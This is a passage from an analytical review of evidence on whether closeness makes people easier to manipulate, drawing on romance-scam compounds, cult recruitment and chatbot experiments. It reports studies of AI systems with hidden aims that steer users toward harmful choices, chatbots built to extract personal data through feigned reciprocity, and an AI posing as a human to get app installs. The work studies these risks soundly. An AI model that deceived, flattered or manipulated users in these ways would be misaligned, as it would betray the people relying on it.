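**κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)**

If the two raters would agree half the time by chance, a kappa of 0.82 means they agreed in 91% of cases. This high agreement shows that they read the notes in the same way, but not that the interviewees were candid. People who fear prosecution have a reason to stress how little choice they had.

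The study's best-known figure is that 87% of scam labour goes into first contact and trust-building. It comes from a single division in Myanmar with about 300 staff, so the 87% is roughly 260 people. Gressel and colleagues worked it out from insiders' accounts, including floor plans that trafficking victims sketched, and from staffing data that personnel managers confirmed. The remaining 13% were upper management, who handled the theft, strategy, money laundering and technical systems.

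Once a worker has gained a victim's trust, a senior specialist takes over. In Burger and Petty's low-ball study, the effect disappeared when a different person made the second request. Syndicates can presumably avoid this because the victim believes the same partner is still writing. If so, the victim's bond is with the invented character rather than with any particular worker.

From late 2024, the team also asked insiders about AI, and all 34 interviewed after that reported using ChatGPT daily. Workers used it to polish their tone, translate messages and draft replies from the chat history. Fewer than 35% described attempts at automation, such as having one worker run several chats at once with a model's help. Nobody reported a syndicate that had fully automated trust-building, and insiders said that trafficked labour was still cheaper than access to the models. Greenberg (2026), in *AI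 Scammers Are Better at Building Trust Than Humans*, reports that the researchers gave another reason not to automate, since compounds sometimes collect ransoms for the people they hold. The interviews ended in 2025, so falling model prices may since have made automation worthwhile.

### Automated conversations with scammers

Interviews depend on memory, and few complete transcripts of romance fraud exist. Spokoyny, Vogler and colleagues therefore built CHATTERBOX, a system in which a language model plays invented victims under human supervision (*Victim as a Service*, 2025). Over seven weeks in the summer of 2025, 4,725 scammer accounts contacted these characters, and the system conversed with 568 of them. The conversations that got past the first few exchanges lasted 7.8 days on average, and the longest lasted 46 days.

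A language model then classified the scammers' tactics. It found attempts to create liking in 95.7% of the conversations and claims of common ground in 78.5%. Reciprocity appeared in only 7.7%, so these scammers relied much more on friendliness than on making the target feel indebted. Urgency or scarcity appeared in only 6.7%, partly because the researchers avoided scams that open with an urgent demand.

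In one 28-day conversation with a character called Jason, the scammer suggested changing apps on day 5. The two then chatted daily about meals and exercise. The scammer asked when Jason went to bed and then claimed to keep almost the same hours. On day 12, the scammer pressed him to install a trading app. Of all the conversations, 63.4% included a request to move to another app, usually early on. Payment details typically came after 70 messages or more, if at all.

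*Send to which account?* (2025) evaluates a similar system in large-scale use against real scammers. Such systems can record what scammers do without relying on anyone's memory. Because they involve no real victim whose decisions could change, they measure what AI evaluators call propensity rather than efficacy.

### What victims lose

The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) counts 23,159 complaints of confidence and romance fraud, with losses of $929 million, up 38% from $672 million in 2024. Many romance-baiting cases probably appear instead under cryptocurrency investment fraud, which cost victims $7.2 billion. But that total also includes people who came through advertisements or investment groups and may never have felt close to a scammer.

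The FTC (2026), the US consumer protection agency, reports that romance-scam losses reported to it rose 22% in 2025. Its alert gives the total as $1.48 million, evidently a misprint for $1.48 billion. Global Dating Insights' *Romance Scams Outpace Other Fraud Types at $1.16 Billion* cites FTC data for the first nine months of the year alone, with 55,604 reports and more than $1.16 billion in losses. The FTC's database includes complaints made to the FBI, so adding the two agencies' totals would count some cases twice.

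Losses over those nine months average about $21,000 per report, but the FTC alert puts the loss at $2,020 per person. The smaller figure is presumably the median, which would mean half of the victims lost less than that and a minority lost very large sums.

Official figures miss most fraud. The FTC's testimony to Congress, *The Rising Scam Economy* (2026), cites research in which only 4.8% of victims of mass-market fraud complained to a government body or a Better Business Bureau, a private organisation that handles consumer complaints. The agency estimates that fraud of all kinds may have cost Americans as much as $195.9 billion in 2024, compared with about $12 billion in reported losses. Embarrassment keeps many romance victims silent, according to *The Mental Health Impacts of Internet Scams*. Other fraud victims don't yet know they have been scammed, as was true of 78% of the 3,780 victims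 of cryptocurrency investment fraud whom an FBI operation contacted in 2025.

### How much of this is due to closeness?

Researchers and police mostly hear about romance fraud when it has worked. *What do we know about online romance fraud studies?*, a review of research from 2000 to 2021, found that most studies were about victims and only eight about offenders. Schokkenbroek and Snaphaan report that the Netherlands registered 494 cases in 2023, of which 264 involved a financial loss, so nearly half of the known targets had lost nothing. People who ignored the first message or got bored after a week don't appear in such figures, so nobody knows what share of targets drop out.

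Scammers also choose whom to court. Insiders told Gressel's team that workers assessed each target's wealth and looked for loneliness, eagerness and a lack of scepticism. They dropped people who had little money, replied rarely, kept raising doubts or developed no emotional rapport with them. Almost everyone who receives the request therefore already feels close to the scammer, and with so few others to compare them with, nobody can calculate the effect of rapport from these cases.

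Screening alone could produce a high success rate. Suppose that 1,000 people reply to a first message, and that 100 of them are so trusting and well off that 10% would invest in a stranger's scheme without any courtship. Only 0.5% of the other 900 would. If the scammers asked all 1,000 immediately, 14 or 15 would pay, or about 1.5%. If they dropped the 900 and courted the 100 for six weeks, and the courtship had no effect, 10% would pay. Courtship would seem to have raised the success rate almost sevenfold, but the whole increase would come from selection.

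But syndicates keep talking to targets for weeks instead of making their request as soon as they know a target's job, savings and temperament. This suggests that their managers believe the extra conversation is profitable beyond its use for screening. The evidence is weak, because forced labour is cheap and the managers have probably never run a controlled test. The 87% figure doesn't isolate the effect of trust-building either, since it also includes mass messaging and screening.

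Large losses are possible without closeness, as the FBI's figures for 2025 show:

| Type of fraud | Complaints | Reported losses | Average per complaint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence and romance | 23,159 | $929 million | $40,100 |
| Tech support | 47,794 | $2,135 million | $44,700 |
| Government impersonation | 32,424 | $798 million | $24,600 |
| Investment | 72,984 | $8,649 million | $118,500 |

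In tech support fraud, the scammer pretends to fix a problem with the victim's computer or account. Spokoyny and colleagues note that these scams rarely last more than a few days, yet the average loss is slightly higher than in romance fraud. Scammers can evidently take as much money through fear and false authority as through affection. The comparison is rough, because different people fall for different frauds and the costliest romance cases may be counted as investment fraud.

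Investment victims also have motives unrelated to the scammer. They want to make money, and *Fake it till you make it* (2026) adds that scammers exploit their wish for personal growth. Someone who has withdrawn a real profit has misleading evidence that the platform works, and might put in more without caring about the scammer. Later, the money already paid becomes a reason to pay "taxes" to get it back. Closeness probably matters most at the first deposit, when the victim has little to go on except the scammer's word.

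The older, crisis version of the scam is better evidence that closeness itself persuades people. A victim who pays an invented partner's hospital bill expects no profit and has seen no rising account balance. Sunk costs can't explain the first payment, though they might explain later ones. Few people would send thousands of dollars to a stranger with the same story, so the relationship must account for much of the difference. But part of that relationship is the expectation of a life together, a false belief that the scammer planted.

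### If the partner is openly an AI

Romance scammers rely on victims believing that a real person wants to meet them or needs money for hospital bills. An AI system that doesn't hide what it is cannot rely on that belief, so evidence from romance fraud is most relevant to AI systems that pose as people, as the model did in the seven-day experiment by Gressel's team.

Most of the trust-building would work without the pretense of a human partner. A chatbot can be clearly identified as one and still message users every morning, remember what they said last week, match their enthusiasm and accept whatever they confess. Much of what victims valued in their "ideal partners" was this kind of attention. Victims also found it hard to let go, which suggests that attachment can persist after people learn the partner was never real. But they became attached while they still believed the partner was human,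 and people who know from the start that they are talking to a machine may not become as attached.

Many victims do seem to stop paying once they learn the truth. The FBI estimates that its warnings to the 3,780 victims saved them $226 million, although these warnings exposed a fake investment as well as a fake friend. If a chatbot that users knew was a chatbot recommended a bad investment, a warning would have no false identity to expose and would have to persuade them that the advice was bad.

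Scammers give up on unpromising targets because each conversation takes up a worker's time. An AI system would have little reason to give up on anyone, since the language model behind CHATTERBOX cost about $2 a day at peak use. It could keep talking for months to people who are sceptical, busy or contented, and romance fraud provides almost no evidence on how they would respond.

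## Recruitment into cults: what field studies found

Religious recruitment is easier to count than romance scams, because most people who stop replying to a scammer never appear in any figures. In the 1960s and 1970s, researchers watched new religious movements (scholars' term for most of what the public calls cults) befriend strangers and invite them to weekend retreats. Some researchers kept track of everyone who came, including those who went home unconvinced.

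Field researchers studied the Unification Church most closely. Sun Myung Moon founded it in Seoul in 1954, and outsiders called its members "Moonies", a name that members now find derogatory. Joining was a far bigger commitment than any favour requested in the experiments on liking. According to Barker's *The Unification Church* (2018), converts spent long hours raising funds and recruiting in public places, and most accepted a marriage partner Moon chose for them.

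### Friendship before belief

In the classic study, *Becoming a World-Saver* (1965), Lofland and Stark observed a small group on the US West Coast from early 1962 to mid-1963. They disguised its name, but it was the Unification Church's first American mission. The group had 21 converts by the end of that period, and the researchers had full information on 15 of them.

They used these cases to build a model with seven conditions, each of which narrows the pool of possible converts. Four concern the person's life before or around the first meeting. Future converts had felt frustrated for a long time, saw their problems in religious terms, were already looking for a new faith, and had reached a turning point, such as a failed exam or a move to a new town. The other three concern relationships. The person had to form a bond with at least one member, have few close ties outside the group (or none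 that interfered), and spend time with members every day.

Converts usually formed bonds with people in the group before they accepted its beliefs. The researchers wrote that "final conversion was coming to accept the opinions of one's friends." One convert, a graduate student in linguistics, was still telling an observer weeks after entrusting his life to the leader that he could not fully reconcile the doctrine with his intellect.

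That seems to contradict the experiment by Santoro and colleagues, in which people who liked a canvasser more were no easier to persuade. But the canvassers had only ten minutes, and nobody risked a friendship by disagreeing with them. A person whose new friends all share one view of the world could lose those friends by rejecting it.

Ties to outsiders had the opposite effect. A newly married student began to accept the doctrine as he grew close to two members, but his wife was uncomfortable at the meetings. One night he came in crying and said he was finished with the group, though he still thought its message was probably true. He did not stop believing until months later. Other converts had nobody nearby who knew them well enough to notice what was happening. One man waited months after accepting the doctrine to tell his mother, who was in Germany.

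Lofland and Stark use the term "verbal converts" for people who professed belief but did little for the group. Most of them became fully committed, but only after daily contact with members. The group therefore pressed them to move into its shared houses, where residents typically paid their wages into a common fund. One woman resisted for about 11 months. Within two months of moving in, she went from lukewarm belief to total dedication, and she later returned to Germany as a missionary.

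Lofland and Stark's study can't show how much friendship increased anyone's chance of joining, because the researchers fitted their model to people who had already converted and did not report how many people the group had approached. Snow and Phillips (1980), in *The Lofland-Stark Conversion Model*, critically reassessed the model, which they called the most widely cited of its kind. Greil and Rudy, in *What Have We Learned from Process Models* (1984), compared it with ten case studies of other groups and found that bonds with members and intensive contact stood out among the seven conditions.

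*The Market for Martyrs* (Iannaccone, 2006), which draws on joint work with Stark, reports that the group's lectures, press releases, radio spots and public meetings produced no converts. Everyone who joined while the researchers were watching was an old friend or relative of a member, or had become close to a member before joining.

Two studies from 1980 found the same pattern elsewhere. Snow, Zurcher and Ekland-Olson (1980), in *Social Networks and Social Movements*, asked why movements recruit some people and not others. *Networks and religion ties that bind* (2014) summarises their finding that successful movements, religious or not, recruit mainly through friends and family. It also describes work by Stark and William Bainbridge on the Mormons, whose main recruiters were ordinary members who befriended outsiders, rather than missionaries. These members had written advice to avoid or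 play down religion while the friendship was forming, and to mention only later that they were Mormons.

Recruitment through friends doesn't prove that friendship persuades. Friends tend to resemble each other, so a convert's friends may have been religious seekers too, and they are also the people most likely to hear about the group. The pattern also varies. In *Sects & Stats*, Lewis (2014) examined several new religions and found that personal networks were not always the main source of first contact, and that the main route changed as a movement developed.

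### Who stayed after the weekend

Questionnaires given to newcomers before they decide avoid some of these problems, because they cover people who leave as well as people who join. Marc Galanter used this approach in *Psychological induction into the large-group* (1980), a study of 104 people at Unification Church workshops in the United States. The full programme lasted 21 days and started with a two-day workshop, after which 71% left. The 29% who continued felt closer to the group and accepted more of its creed than those who left. Of the 104 people, 9% eventually joined.

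The people who joined had weaker personal ties outside the church than those who stayed past the first weekend but left later. Both groups felt equally close to the church and believed its teachings to the same degree. Closeness may therefore have helped keep people there beyond the first weekend, while the decision to join may have depended more on their ties outside the church. However, only about nine people joined (9% of 104) and about 21 left late, so the study could easily have missed a real difference in closeness.

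Eileen Barker's larger study in Britain resulted in *The Making of a Moonie* (1984). In *Stepping out of the Ivory Tower* (2011), Barker recalls that the church invited her to study it, and that she spent about two years securing independent funding and a list of all its British members. She picked members at random for interviews that usually lasted eight hours or more, and lived in the church's centres for days or weeks at a time. She also gave questionnaires to members and to control groups of non-members. British Religion in Numbers, a data archive, lists responses from 224 members, 217 workshop attendees and 1,621 workshop applicants.

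She also followed more than 1,000 people who agreed to attend a residential workshop in the London area in 1979. Ninety per cent did not join, and most of those who did had left of their own accord within two years.

Later accounts of her figures differ slightly. In a review of the book, Sexton (1984), in *Tuna-fishing Messiah*, says that 10% joined for more than a week and 4% were full-time members two years later. *Notes on Brainwashing & 'Cults'* quotes a version with 8% and just under 4%, and Iannaccone gives 5% after one year. Together they give a fair picture of what happened to every 1,000 guests:

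| Time since the workshop | Still involved |
|---|---|
| More than a week | 80 to 100 |
| One year | about 50 |
| Two years | just under 40 |

Nine out of ten guests left almost immediately, but the losses then slowed. Of those who joined for more than a week, 40% to 50% were still there two years later. The people the group suited least had left first, so the slower losses are not evidence that its hold grew stronger over time.

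The guests were a selected group, because they had agreed to spend a weekend with the church. Many more people visited one of its centres, and Iannaccone reports that fewer than one in 200 of these visitors were still in the movement two years later. If the 40 members who remained from every 1,000 guests were fewer than one in 200 of all visitors, there were more than 8,000 visitors for every 1,000 guests.

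Even so, 40 recruits from a year of workshops was a useful intake for a movement with at most a few hundred members in Britain. If the church had offered the same weekend to a million similar people, nearly 40,000 would have been full-time members two years later. By comparison, Barker (1986), in *Religious Movements*, estimates that 30,000 or more people may have passed through the movement in the West during the 1970s, but that it never had more than 10,000 full-time members there.

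### What love bombing can and can't explain

Members showed guests at these workshops a great deal of affection, keeping them company all the time, praising them and taking an interest in whatever they said. Sexton repeats two of Barker's own experiences. In Liverpool someone told her she had a beautiful nose, and in San Francisco she received a rose as "beautiful person of the weekend".

Such concentrated affection towards newcomers is known as love bombing. The phrase dates from the 1970s and is usually credited to members of the Unification Church, who meant it favourably. Critics of the church then used it as an accusation. Barker put it in quotation marks in a chapter title, next to "environmental control" and "deception".

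About 90% of the people who experienced love bombing in London did not join the church, which rules out the strongest claims about the practice. But the counts don't show that it had no effect. The church wanted guests to give up their careers and their choice of spouse, and quite possibly hardly anyone would have agreed to this after a weekend of lectures from polite but distant hosts.

Nobody ran that comparison, so the 40 long-term members per 1,000 guests are only an upper limit on how many members affection added. It may have added very few, because some people came for other reasons. Barker thinks the church's religious teaching drew a considerable number of them.

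Recruiters also mixed affection with secrecy. According to Sexton, 18% of American members said they had learned only after joining that the group was Moon's church. Practice varied, however. In *Brainwashing and the Moonies*, Galanti (1984) describes posing as a young woman who had wandered by chance into a centre in the San Francisco Bay area. Recruiters in the area had a reputation for hiding who they were, but her hosts identified themselves at once. She had gone there looking for deprivation, so getting plenty of sleep and food disarmed her.

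### Coercion or choice

Psychologists and sociologists argued for years over whether people who joined such groups had chosen freely. Most of those who saw coercion were psychologists or psychiatrists. They built on Robert Jay Lifton's 1961 book about "thought reform" in Communist China, where captors tried to remake people's beliefs by controlling everything around them. Margaret Singer, a clinical psychologist who treated former cult members, applied the idea to groups that held nobody by force. According to a court brief by her critics, which *Notes on Brainwashing & 'Cults'* quotes at second hand, she held that affection worked better than force.

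Her side could cite former members who described a loss of control, and the deaths at Jonestown. In November 1978, more than 900 followers of the preacher Jim Jones died at their settlement in Guyana, most of them by drinking poison in a ritual they had rehearsed. But Barker notes that some were shot as they tried to escape and that nearly 300 were under 17. Jonestown is evidence of the power a leader can gain over people isolated in a jungle, but it provides little evidence of how they came to join.

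Former members' accounts can also mislead, because many of the best-known ones came from people who had been through "deprogramming", in which relatives paid someone to kidnap a member and hold them until they renounced the group. Barker reports that people who left on their own were consistently less critical. Deprogrammers told their captives that they had been brainwashed, which helps explain why many of them came to say so. But people who were badly harmed may also have been less able to leave without help.

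Barker and most other sociologists thought that converts had made a choice. They cited the high drop-out rates and psychological tests on which members scored much like anyone else, although some clinicians rejected the test results. They also pointed out that thought reform had achieved little even with prisoners. Edgar Schein, who studied Americans captured in the Korean War, considered the Chinese programme a relative failure given the effort that went into it.

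Two sociologists tried to explain why the idea of brainwashing was so popular. Richardson, in *A critique of brainwashing claims*, argues that it suited nearly everyone because it put all the blame on the movement and none on the convert or the family. Robbins, in *Constructing Cultist "Mind Control"*, sees the dispute over coercion as a cover for wider conflicts between new movements and established institutions. Both may be right about people's motives, but those motives don't show that the brainwashing claim is false. Some sociologists also had interests of their own, since they attended conferences that the Unification Church paid for, a practice Barker publicly defended.

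Supporters of the coercion theory replied that they had never claimed it worked on everyone. A technique that recruits 4% of people after one weekend could still override the judgement of that 4%. This is a fair reply to anyone who treats the drop-out rate as proof of free choice, but it also makes the theory hard to test. If both joining and leaving are compatible with coercion, supporters need another way to tell whether a particular convert was coerced.

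Separating the recruiters' methods from their results resolves part of the dispute. The counts measure what AI evaluators call efficacy, which was low, but not whether the methods were manipulative. Hiding the church's name from guests bypasses their ability to reason about joining, even if they leave on Sunday evening. It is harder to condemn recruiters for winning a lifelong member by telling the truth and being very kind. According to *Geopolitical Mission Strategy*, courts in Japan have found the church's recruiting illegal.

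The two sides also disagreed less about affection than their language suggests. Lofland and Stark's work became a foundation of the sociological view, yet in their account, people whose ties outside the group have weakened accept its doctrine because their friends do. Barker mentions that two other scholars asked in 1983 whether this was really so different from brainwashing.

### When the affection comes from a single model

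A chatbot can supply the affection, but it lacks most of the other means these groups used to keep people. Someone who had moved into a shared house and handed over their wages would lose their home, income and friends by leaving. A woman who chats with an AI every evening would lose one relationship by stopping, but she would keep her job and her flat. Her sister may well ask why she has installed an app she doesn't need, and she doesn't live with believers who would talk her out of her doubts.

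In other ways a model is better placed than a religious group. Lofland and Stark thought that full commitment required daily or even hourly access to members, which meant living close to them. A chatbot offers that kind of access without anyone having to move. Conversations with a chatbot are also less visible to outsiders. Friends will notice if someone moves into a commune, but they may not know what that person discusses with a chatbot, and so may have no chance to object.

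The Unification Church also had a fixed doctrine, which probably put off many guests who enjoyed the members' company. A chatbot can go along with whatever a user already half believes, and some users have built whole belief systems with one.

Galanter's results suggest checking users' other relationships as well as their feelings about the chatbot. Two users may feel equally close to a chatbot, but the one with nobody else to talk to could be much more likely to comply with its requests.

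## Single-conversation experiments with warm or personal chatbots

Researchers can control a chatbot's manner far more precisely than a recruiter's or a scammer's. They can give two groups the same arguments in different tones, or give one version of the chatbot a hidden aim, and then measure what people believe, reveal or do. In the experiments described here, participants usually talked to an unfamiliar AI for about ten minutes.

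### Closeness in fifteen minutes

People can feel close to an AI after one short exchange. Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues (2026), in *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions*, ran an online version of the exercise that Aron and colleagues had used to make strangers feel close. For about 15 minutes, 492 students at German universities swapped answers to a series of questions with a partner. The partner's answers came either from real people or from a language model playing invented students.

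When students believed they were talking to a person, the model's answers to the more personal questions made them feel closer than real people's answers did. Kleinert and colleagues think this was because the model disclosed more about its fictional personas. Students who believed their partner was an AI felt less close and wrote shorter replies, but they still became closer to it over the session. Romance fraud leaves open whether people can grow close to a partner they know from the start is a machine, and this result partly answers that question, though only for students in a first conversation.

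The researchers had collected all the answers in advance, so no partner could react to anything a student wrote. People can evidently feel close to someone who shares a lot but never responds to them. A chatbot that does respond might make them feel even closer.

The experiment can't show whether closeness made the students more compliant. The researchers included a trust game played for money but left it out of their analysis because of extreme ceiling effects (scores bunched near the maximum). *Uncanny Valley in Conversation*, which varies how much an AI counsellor discloses about itself, also measures intimacy and trust rather than compliance.

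### The same arguments in a warmer tone

*Personalized to Persuade* comes closest to measuring the rapport effect among the experiments on a chatbot's tone. Yazan and colleagues told 407 UK adults about a fictional city, Harborview, that faces worsening floods. Experts want to set money aside for the risks of a new barrier system, which would leave less for other public services. Participants said whether they would approve the experts' budget and rated their confidence in the experts from 0 to 100. They then asked questions of an AI assistant, which argued that the experts had exaggerated the risks. Afterwards, they decided on the budget and rated their confidence again.

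Every participant got the same counterarguments, which the researchers had written in advance. The warm assistants praised the participant's question and added emojis, and the neutral ones did neither. Half of each type also tailored their explanations to the participant's job, studies or hobbies.

| Assistant | Average fall in confidence in the experts | Initial approvers who then rejected the budget |
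|---|---|---|
| Neutral, untailored | 11.5 points | 60% |
| Neutral, tailored | 4.4 points | 54% |
| Warm, untailored | 4.0 points | 58% |
| Warm, tailored | 8.2 points | 56% |

The plainest assistant reduced confidence the most. Adding only warmth shrank the reduction by nearly 8 points, as did adding only tailoring, but an assistant with both reduced confidence almost as much as the plain one. Averaged over the tailored and untailored versions, warmth weakened the effect by about 2 points, with a margin of error of nearly 5 points. The safest conclusion is that warmth didn't help, and it may have made the assistant less effective when answers were untailored. Yazan and colleagues suggest that praise may have looked like an attempt to persuade, or that emojis may have made the assistant seem less competent, but they didn't test either idea.

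The budget decision is closer to compliance than the confidence rating is, and warmth made no observed difference to it. Among people who had first approved the budget, 57% switched after talking to a warm assistant and 57% after talking to a neutral one. However, there were only 291 such people, so the true effect could be as large as 11 percentage points in either direction. The assistant also never recommended a decision, so rejecting the budget was not a favour to it, whereas the confederate in the experiments between people asked for something.

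The difference in warmth was also small. Participants rated the neutral assistants 4.5 out of 7 for warmth, already above the midpoint, and the warm ones 5.4. They felt equally comfortable relying on either kind. The assistant's behaviour had hardly changed what people felt, so there was little felt rapport to affect their decisions. The researchers changed only the assistant's instructions, whereas training a model to be warmer can also alter its accuracy.

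Another result is weak evidence against warmth as a channel for manipulation. Participants who considered the assistant honest and unbiased moved further from the experts, but among those who rated its honesty and lack of bias equally, the ones who felt more comfortable relying on it moved less. Participants gave these ratings after making their decision, so the decision may have influenced the ratings.

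### Hidden aims and flattery

Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, built assistants that secretly worked against the user, whereas Yazan's assistant had no incentive to favor one decision. Some of the 233 participants chose between hypothetical products, such as fitness trackers, and others chose between ways to handle an imagined emotional problem, such as a conflict with a close friend. Each choice had one good option and three harmful ones. Participants rated the options, talked to an assistant for at least ten turns and then rated them again.

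One assistant was neutral and tried to help the participant. A second, manipulative assistant had instructions to steer the participant towards a particular harmful option. A third had the same instructions plus a list of psychological tactics, including flattery to create "artificial rapport".

| Assistant | Product choices that shifted to a harmful option | Emotional choices that shifted to a harmful option |
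|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 28.3% | 12.8% |
| Hidden aim | 61.4% | 42.3% |
| Hidden aim and tactics | 59.6% | 41.5% |

The hidden aim made a large difference, and adding a list of tactics had no further detectable effect. This fits Google DeepMind's finding that how often a model manipulates does not consistently predict how much it influences people. But the result is weak evidence that flattery doesn't work. The assistant without the list could also flatter, and its instructions already told it to consider each participant's personality and vulnerabilities. Even with the list, the assistant used charm in only about one reply in seven. With about 40 people in each group, the experiment could also have missed a difference of ten percentage points.

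The tactics may have made some people suspicious. In the product choices, 29% of those whose assistant had the list of tactics mentioned signs of an ulterior motive, compared with 13% of those whose assistant had only the hidden aim, though this difference could be due to chance.

### Getting people to reveal things

People can reveal personal information without changing their minds about anything, and feeling safe may matter more than hearing a good argument. In *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information*, Zhan, Carrillo and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 502 people to an ordinary chatbot or to one of three kinds built to collect personal details. The direct kind just asked for them. The "user-benefits" kind answered the participant's question first and then asked. The reciprocal kind also answered first, but it added empathy, reassurance about confidentiality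 and short stories about other people's experiences, so that the sharing would seem mutual.

The reciprocal chatbot collected more than the ordinary one but less than the other two. The paper's abstract calls its social approach the most effective, which is true only if participants' feelings about the chatbot also count. Participants saw less risk in it than in the two blunter chatbots and trusted it about as much as the ordinary one. None reported discomfort with it, whereas participants were uncomfortable in a third of the conversations with the direct chatbot.

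People also lied less to the reciprocal chatbot than to the direct and user-benefits chatbots. Zhan and colleagues compared a sample of participants' statements with their records on the recruitment site and confirmed that 40 people had given false details. Of these, 33 had talked to the direct or user-benefits chatbot, four to the reciprocal one and three to the ordinary one. The totals for how much information each chatbot collected include false details, so the reciprocal chatbot was probably closer to the direct and user-benefits chatbots in true information than in total information.

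The user-benefits chatbot is the fairest comparison for the reciprocal one, which followed the same steps and added social ones. Compared with it, the reciprocal chatbot's empathy made people less wary but did not lead them to disclose more in one conversation. The result might be different over six weeks, since someone who feels interrogated has little reason to come back. A few participants disliked the chatbot's stories, which they found inauthentic coming from a machine.

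Having a conversation at all seems to have mattered more than its tone. When asked for personal details on a form, 24% of people gave at least some, compared with more than 90% of those who talked to a data-collecting chatbot. Similarly, in the Polish street experiments, a brief exchange raised donations more than mentioning a common bond did.

### Listening against facts

The largest experiments on AI persuasion concern political opinions. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested 19 models with 76,977 UK adults on 707 political issues. They gave the models one of eight sets of instructions. Models told only to be as persuasive as possible moved opinions by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, and models told to supply facts and evidence moved them by 10.6.

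Deep canvassing, the strategy closest to rapport, has the persuader ask about the other person's experiences and listen before making a case. It was less persuasive than the basic instruction. Giving models information about the participant increased persuasion by only 0.4 points on average. Each extra factual claim was associated with a gain of about 0.3 points, and some conversations contained more than 25 claims. The methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate, so many of these claims were wrong.

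A model that spends its turns listening probably makes fewer claims, which could explain why deep canvassing did badly even if listening itself did no harm. The experiment therefore doesn't measure the effect of rapport, because that would require the same arguments in both groups. Santoro and colleagues kept the story the same while varying how well human canvassers listened, and they also found no benefit.

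*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* compares AI models with human persuaders, including champion debaters and professional canvassers. The models changed more opinions than any of these groups. When the researchers limited a model to human speed and message length, it did no better than debaters who had practised against the AI. Under these limits, participants felt less understood by the model, but how much they felt they had learned fell nearly twice as much.

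In 71% of the human conversations, the persuader reported relying more on stories, the other person's values or listening than on facts. These conversations were no more persuasive than the fact-led ones. But the persuaders chose their own approach, so those who relied on facts may have differed in other ways.

### From opinions to actions

Facts seem to matter much less when the aim is to get people to act. For *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had AI models talk to 14,779 UK adults about real petitions on subjects such as child poverty and facial recognition. Participants could then sign the petitions with their own name and email address. In the second of two experiments, talking to a persuasive model raised the share who signed by 19.7 percentage points.

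That experiment compared eight strategies. Supplying facts about the issue was among the best ways to change opinions but raised signing the least, by 16.2 points. Combining all the strategies raised signing the most, by 23.7 points. Across the eight, the effect on opinions had no detectable correlation with the effect on signing.

The strategies included emotional appeals, planning exactly when and how to act, and leading people through a series of growing commitments, much as some romance scammers begin with a small request. None of them was rapport or listening, so the experiment can't show whether closeness would have produced more signatures. It does show that a method's effect on opinions is a poor guide to its effect on actions, which weakens any argument from the opinion studies that rapport can't matter.

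The models mostly got signatures from people who already agreed with the petition, which is very different from getting people to act against their own interests.

Donations are closer to the favours in the experiments between people. In another experiment from the expert study, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to an AI raised the average gift by 21 pence, and talking to a professional fundraiser raised it by 7 pence. Participants found the AI more empathetic and more enjoyable to talk to, but they also thought it had made better arguments and taught them more. Any of these differences might explain the larger gifts.

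As in the experiments between people, liking may affect what people do for someone more than what they believe. The effect on disclosure may fall in between, because people need to feel safe revealing something private, and empathy can help with that. Rapport should therefore be most likely to influence actions, but none of these experiments compared responses to the same request after a warm conversation and after a neutral one.

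### Ten minutes with a stranger

Short conversations are not enough reason to dismiss the weak results for warmth. Burger's participants became more helpful after sitting silently with someone for a few minutes, so liking can affect compliance quickly. If friendly chatbots had a similarly large and general effect, studies would probably have shown some sign of it by now.

But a ten-minute conversation with praise and emojis lacks most of what the woman in the earlier example has with her chatbot. Over six weeks, she has told it about her sister, tried out its advice, and made talking to it part of her evening. If she refuses its request, she may worry that the next conversation will feel different. A paid participant has no next conversation to worry about, and ten minutes is too short for attachment to develop.

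*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* cautions that its persuaders and participants were strangers, and that existing relationships can make messages unusually effective. The AI's advantage might disappear against a human whom the audience already knows and trusts. But the AI was also a stranger, so the experiments may also understate what a familiar chatbot could do.

The effects of a single conversation also fade. When the same team followed up with participants five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. Its effect on donations was no longer detectable after four and a half months. A chatbot that someone talks to every evening can repeat its arguments long before the effects of the first conversation fade.

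## Experiments in which people use a chatbot for days or months

Trials that last for days or weeks give people time to become close to a chatbot. No published trial has yet fully tested whether this closeness makes people easier to manipulate, but several address part of this question.

### A friend for a week

For the app experiment in *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel's team recruited volunteers from a university community for what it described as a study of how people form relationships online. Each volunteer messaged two partners on WhatsApp for seven days, spending at least 15 minutes a day with each. The volunteers believed both partners were people, but one was an AI. The other was someone from the university whom the team had trained for six hours. Both followed the same general plan, which drew on scammers' playbooks and victims' chats, and kept the friendship platonic.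 On the seventh day, each partner tried to persuade the volunteer to install a harmless app.

Of the 32 people who started, 22 finished. They trusted the AI more than the human partner, based on their average score across several questionnaires about trust and connection (p = 0.007, meaning a gap this large would occur by chance about seven times in 1,000 if there were no real difference). The gap was clearest in emotional trust, such as feeling able to confide in the partner. Volunteers also thought the AI more likely to keep a promise, but that gap could be due to chance. One volunteer called the AI's company "almost addictive". In the end, 46% installed the AI's app and 18% installed the human partner's.

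With only 22 people, those percentages mean ten people and four. The paper calls the difference significant but reports no test of it. If the requests had gone to two separate groups of 22, Fisher's exact test, a standard test for small samples, would give a p of about 0.10. But the same 22 people received both requests, so the right test compares those who installed only the AI's app with those who installed only the human partner's. The paper doesn't report how many people installed both, and the answer depends on that number:

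| Installed both apps | Only the AI's app | Only the human partner's app | p (paired exact test) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | 0 | 0.03 |
| 3 | 7 | 1 | 0.07 |
| 2 | 8 | 2 | 0.11 |
| 1 | 9 | 3 | 0.15 |
| 0 | 10 | 4 | 0.18 |

In the first row, six people installed exactly one app, and all six chose the AI's. If each had been equally likely to choose either app, the probability of a result this one-sided would be 2 × (1/2)⁶, or about 0.03. Only this row's probability is below 0.05, the usual threshold for statistical significance. The first row is quite possible, since anyone willing to install the less trusted partner's app may well have installed the more trusted partner's too, but it can't be assumed.

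The two apps also differed. The AI recommended a productivity app and the human partners recommended a puzzle app, each with its own pretext, so some volunteers may have had more use for the productivity app. Swapping the apps for half of the volunteers would have controlled for this.

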